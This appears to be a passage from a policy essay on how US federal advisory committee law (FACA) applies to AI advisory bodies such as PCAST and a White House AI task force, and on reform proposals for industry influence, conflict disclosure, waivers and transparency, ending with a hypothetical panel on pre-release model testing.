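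All the members are officials, but some know the industry well. Kupor spent years as an executive at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that PCAST member Marc Andreessen co-founded. In his interview with Curi, he argued against rigid legislation, saying it would assume "a static set of knowledge" and could have unintended consequences. He thought the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

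Curi also described a split within the administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had quietly encouraged some oversight, including a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews leading models. Sacks and Michael worried that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition. So even an administration close to the industry does not automatically adopt the industry's preferences as policy.

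Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Kupor planned to begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and said the task force would stay in close touch with the AI companies. The task force is not required to give these groups equal time.

### Whether FACA reaches these arrangements

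FACA matters for PCAST because the council includes outsiders and gives collective advice to the president. The order that created PCAST applies the law only "insofar as" it may apply, a common phrase that leaves room to argue that Congress cannot tell a president how to take advice. But the same order assigns FACA duties to the energy secretary, and the government announced the November meeting in advance.

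The task force is almost certainly exempt from FACA, which does not cover groups made up entirely of full-time federal officials. Meeting with companies would not change that. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington considered critics' claim that industry lobbyists had been de facto members of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. The court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote in the group's decisions or, where the group works by consensus, a veto over them. Under that test, AI executives could attend the task force's meetings and comment on its drafts, and the public would have no right under FACA to attend or to see the papers.

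FACA probably does not cover the lunch or the accord either. It applies when the government seeks advice from people as a group, and a company that promises to hire an auditor is not giving advice. It also would not cover a private conversation between Zuckerberg and the president, however much that conversation influenced policy. FACA might apply if officials set up a standing group of the companies that signed the accord and asked it to recommend the minimum standards together. That group would look much more like an advisory committee, and the government would have to charter it and open its meetings or explain why the law did not apply.

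These limits are reasonable, because a president could hardly govern if every meeting with a business leader required advance public notice, and the task force's members are officials whom Congress can call to testify. But the limits also make the least formal channels the hardest to check. The government has canceled the one PCAST meeting at which outsiders might have watched executives discuss AI risk, while the task force has continued to set deadlines under the accord. The task force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on October 15, so its recommendations should reach Trump by about the middle of February 2027, with or without the council's report.

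## Proposed rules for AI advisory panels and their costs

The most detailed proposals for reforming advisory committees cover all committees, not just those on AI. ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, adopted eleven recommendations in 2011 after surveying agencies and interviewing dozens of specialists. Members of Congress have introduced bills to amend FACA since 2008. POGO and the Federation of American Scientists have also published lists of proposed reforms.

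Requests about AI have been narrower. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, then lifted the order after 18 days of private negotiation. In August Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) released a letter in which five senators asked what public standards the administration used to restrict a model, and whether independent experts could help with testing. Tucker (2026) reported that week in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were confidential. The senators didn't say who should choose the experts or what they should disclose, so anyone designing an AI panel has to take those rules from the general proposals.

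### Why the amendment bills failed

Representative William Lacy Clay of Missouri introduced the first bill in 2008 and reintroduced it in every Congress for a decade. The House passed versions in 2008, 2010, 2017 and 2019. The first two stalled in a Senate committee, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 2015* (2016). The 2017 bill reached the Senate's calendar in March 2018, but LegiScan's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 2017* (2017) lists no action after that. A House committee approved a successor in 2021, but it went no further, according to LegiScan's *Federal Advisory Committee Transparency Act* (2021).

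The bills seem to have failed more from neglect than from open opposition. In the 2019 debate (Congressional Record, *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 2019*, 2019), Republican Mark Meadows supported Clay's bill and joked that Washington got things done in two ways, "slow and never". There was some resistance, since the 2010 vote was 250 to 124 and Clay's allies had revised the 2019 bill to address concerns from the Department of Health and Human Services.

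Cost may have been one of those concerns. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2015 version would cost about $15 million a year, or less than $1 million per major agency. That would have added about 4.5 percent to the $334 million the government spent on committees in fiscal 2014. The 2019 bill provided no new money, so agencies would have had to cover the cost from their existing budgets.

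### Choosing members

ACUS recommended that agencies announce a new committee's mission and invite nominations from the public, experts and the groups its work would affect. The 2019 bill would have required agencies to seek nominations at least every two years and to consider public comments before appointing anyone. Agencies would also have had to publish who nominated each member and why they chose that person.

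These rules are meant to stop officials from filling panels with their own contacts. Open nominations would not have balanced the FCC's broadband committee, because the FCC passed over nearly all the local officials who were nominated. Requiring the FCC to publish reasons for its choices might have helped more. The main drawback of the rules is delay, and ACUS found that most of the delay in forming committees already arose within the agencies.

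POGO proposed something closer to a cap on industry seats. It wanted the FCC's security council and its working groups to have equal participation from industry, academia, government and civil society groups without industry ties. That would give industry about a quarter of the seats, far fewer than it has had. The 2019 bill set no limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* mentions "representation limits" in a heading, but recommends only that Congress require a range of expertise.

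The usual objection to a cap is that a few companies employ most of the people who build the most advanced AI models. Outsiders may not know how those companies test a model or where the tests fail. The record of the drug panels offers some support for this objection, since their members' average expertise fell after Congress tightened conflict rules. But a panel can learn what companies know without giving them most of the votes. According to Scientific American, 19 of the 28 members of President Biden's science council were academic researchers, though that council covered all of science and so did not need 19 AI specialists.

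### Screening, waivers and votes

ACUS and the 2019 bill would both have made agencies appoint independent experts as special government employees and reserve the "representative" label for people who speak for an outside interest. Under the bill, an ethics official would also have had to check each member's status. These rules address the mislabeling of scientists that GAO found in 2004.

They would do much less about an industry-staffed AI panel. An executive who speaks for a chip company is correctly labeled a representative, and would still not have to report any investments. Clay's 2009 bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, would have made such representatives disclose conflicts too, but the version the House passed in 2010 did not. Clay said he had amended the bill after hearing from the Office of Government Ethics. Representative Jo Bonner of Alabama complained in the Congressional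 Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 2010* (2010) that Democrats had "watered down" an earlier draft, though he supported the final one.

Financial disclosure can discourage people from serving. The Federation of American Scientists says members have to complete the disclosure form before every meeting, even when nothing has changed, and proposes an electronic version that would let them confirm there are no changes. It cites a 14 percent fall in committee membership during the first Trump administration as evidence of a recruiting problem. But that administration also disbanded committees and barred some scientists with agency grants from serving, so the fall doesn't show that paperwork drove people away. The Commerce Department asks for a report only at appointment and once a year, which suggests that agencies could reduce the burden without a new law. Having to sell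 stock may discourage people who work at AI companies more than the form does.

Waivers are easier to fix. ACUS wanted agencies to post them online without waiting for a request. The 2019 bill would also have required agencies to publish a summary of the conflict and the reason for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before a meeting, and to disclose recusals. Before an AI panel's chairman gave any advice, the public could then have seen which of his holdings required a waiver. Members would lose some privacy, but the FDA already posts its waivers and still finds advisers.

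Another option is to let experts with conflicts of interest speak but not vote. Neither ACUS nor the 2019 bill proposed this, but the FDA's tobacco committee and the television committee both had nonvoting industry seats. The panel keeps the expert's knowledge without giving the company a vote. This works best when a panel decides by voting. If members negotiate a report until everyone accepts it, a persuasive expert without a vote may have as much influence as anyone else.

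### Drafts, dissents and replies

The 2010 and 2019 bills would have applied FACA's open-meeting rules to subcommittees and working groups. ACUS opposed this unless Congress also exempted "preparatory work", which it thought could include drafting documents and "pre-decisional deliberations". That exemption would cover much of what working groups do. The telephone security group's dispute over Homeland Security's edits, for example, took place during drafting, so it would have stayed private.

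POGO suggested that working groups keep detailed notes and post them. This would be less burdensome than holding every meeting in public and would let engineers speak informally, but the note-taker could leave out an awkward disagreement. ACUS also wanted agencies to post draft reports as early as possible before a meeting. Reports would be harder to sanitize if readers could compare successive drafts and see which passages had been removed.

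On an AI panel, some of this material, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards, could be dangerous to publish. Agencies can already close sessions on sensitive subjects, so an openness rule would not have to make that material public.

None of these proposals would require a committee to publish dissents. The 2019 bill called for a statement of how the committee had reached its advice, and for detailed minutes within 45 days. The 2010 version had called for a transcript or recording within 30 days. The agriculture department's biotechnology committee had no such rule, but it published members' signed comments, which showed who had opposed what. Publishing dissents costs almost nothing, but members who can publish their own views may have less reason to compromise.

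Officials can ignore even a well-argued dissent. In July 2025 Senators Gary Peters and Bill Cassidy introduced the *Federal Advisory Committee Database Act*, which would require GSA to publish each committee's recommendations and, "if feasible", whether the agency had carried them out. GSA would also have to publish each member's ethics status and who appointed them. The agency would not have to give reasons or meet a deadline, so the bill is weaker than the 90-day reply rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now dropping. The published information would also need checking, because GAO found that about 29 percent of the cost figures it examined for 11 committees did not match the agencies' own records.

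An agency also needs staff who can judge the advice. Former FCC employees told POGO that the agency had relied on its security council because its own expertise had not kept up with the technology. POGO recommended hiring more engineers and creating an independent office under the chief technology officer. Such staff could also write the first draft of a panel's report. Staff from a federally funded research center already prepare most reports for the president's science council, according to Scientific American.

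The obvious place to find government AI experts is the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were informally reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Hiring government experts makes an agency less dependent on companies but does not protect the experts from political pressure. It is probably also the most expensive reform, because the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

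### The risk of private advice

Officials may stop using panels if the rules for them become too strict. ACUS found that confusion about what FACA covers could discourage agencies from forming committees or lead them to find "work-arounds". The FDA's expert panels seem to be one such work-around. The White House's AI task force doesn't need one, since its officials can meet the companies directly, as they did with six before the December announcement on outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

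Under the 2010 and 2015 bills, anyone from outside government who regularly took part in a committee's meetings as if they were a member would have counted as one, even without a vote. This would have overridden the court ruling on Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and it might have brought the AI task force under FACA if the same executives kept attending its meetings. The 2019 bill left this clause out, and even the earlier bills would not have covered separate conversations with each company.

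Companies already have this private access, so keeping the rules for panels loose would not bring those conversations into the open. The objection is stronger when an official is deciding whether to set up a panel at all. It is a good reason to start with quick measures, such as posting waivers and drafts, before adding rules that delay every meeting.

### A 15-seat panel on testing

Suppose the Commerce Department asks a 15-member panel whether AI developers should have to let outsiders test their most advanced models before release.

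Under present rules, the department could appoint nine people from AI, chip and cloud companies as representatives. It could fill the other six seats with special government employees: three professors, a consumer advocate, a state official and someone from a nonprofit that tests models. A working group made up mostly of company employees could then write the report in private, and the full panel could vote 10 to 5 for voluntary tests that each company designs for itself.

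Under the 2019 bill, all nine company members would have kept their votes and been properly labeled as representatives, but the public would have known who nominated them and could have followed the working group. Changing who votes would require a cap on company seats or making those seats nonvoting.

Now suppose the department adopts POGO's four equal groups. Fifteen seats don't divide evenly by four, so it gives four each to industry, academia and civil society and three to government. Two of the industry members work for AI developers and can't vote, but the other two can because they work for a bank and a hospital that only use AI. One professor is a paid consultant to a developer, so she can't vote either. That leaves 12 voting members.

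| | Present rules | With the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 15 members, nine from AI, chip and cloud companies | 12 members, two from companies that use AI |
| Who discloses finances to the agency | The six special government employees | All 15 members |
| Who drafts | A working group made up mostly of company employees | Government technical staff, with comments from a working group |
| What the public sees | Members' names, the panel's open meetings and the final report | Also nominations, waivers, drafts, working-group notes and dissents |
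| What the agency must do | Nothing | Reply with reasons within 90 days |

The developers' engineers can still tell the panel that a short test would miss problems that appear only after weeks of use. If explaining this would reveal a weakness in a model, the panel can hear them in a closed session. The other members can take the warning into account without letting the developers decide whether testing should be mandatory.

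The new panel could be biased in another direction, because civil society and government members hold seven of the 12 votes and can outvote everyone else. If one of them works for a nonprofit that charges for testing models, the nonprofit would gain business from mandatory testing, so the department should screen that member as carefully as the professor. Finding and screening all the members might also take most of a year, and by then the developers could be selling models that the panel's tests were not designed for.
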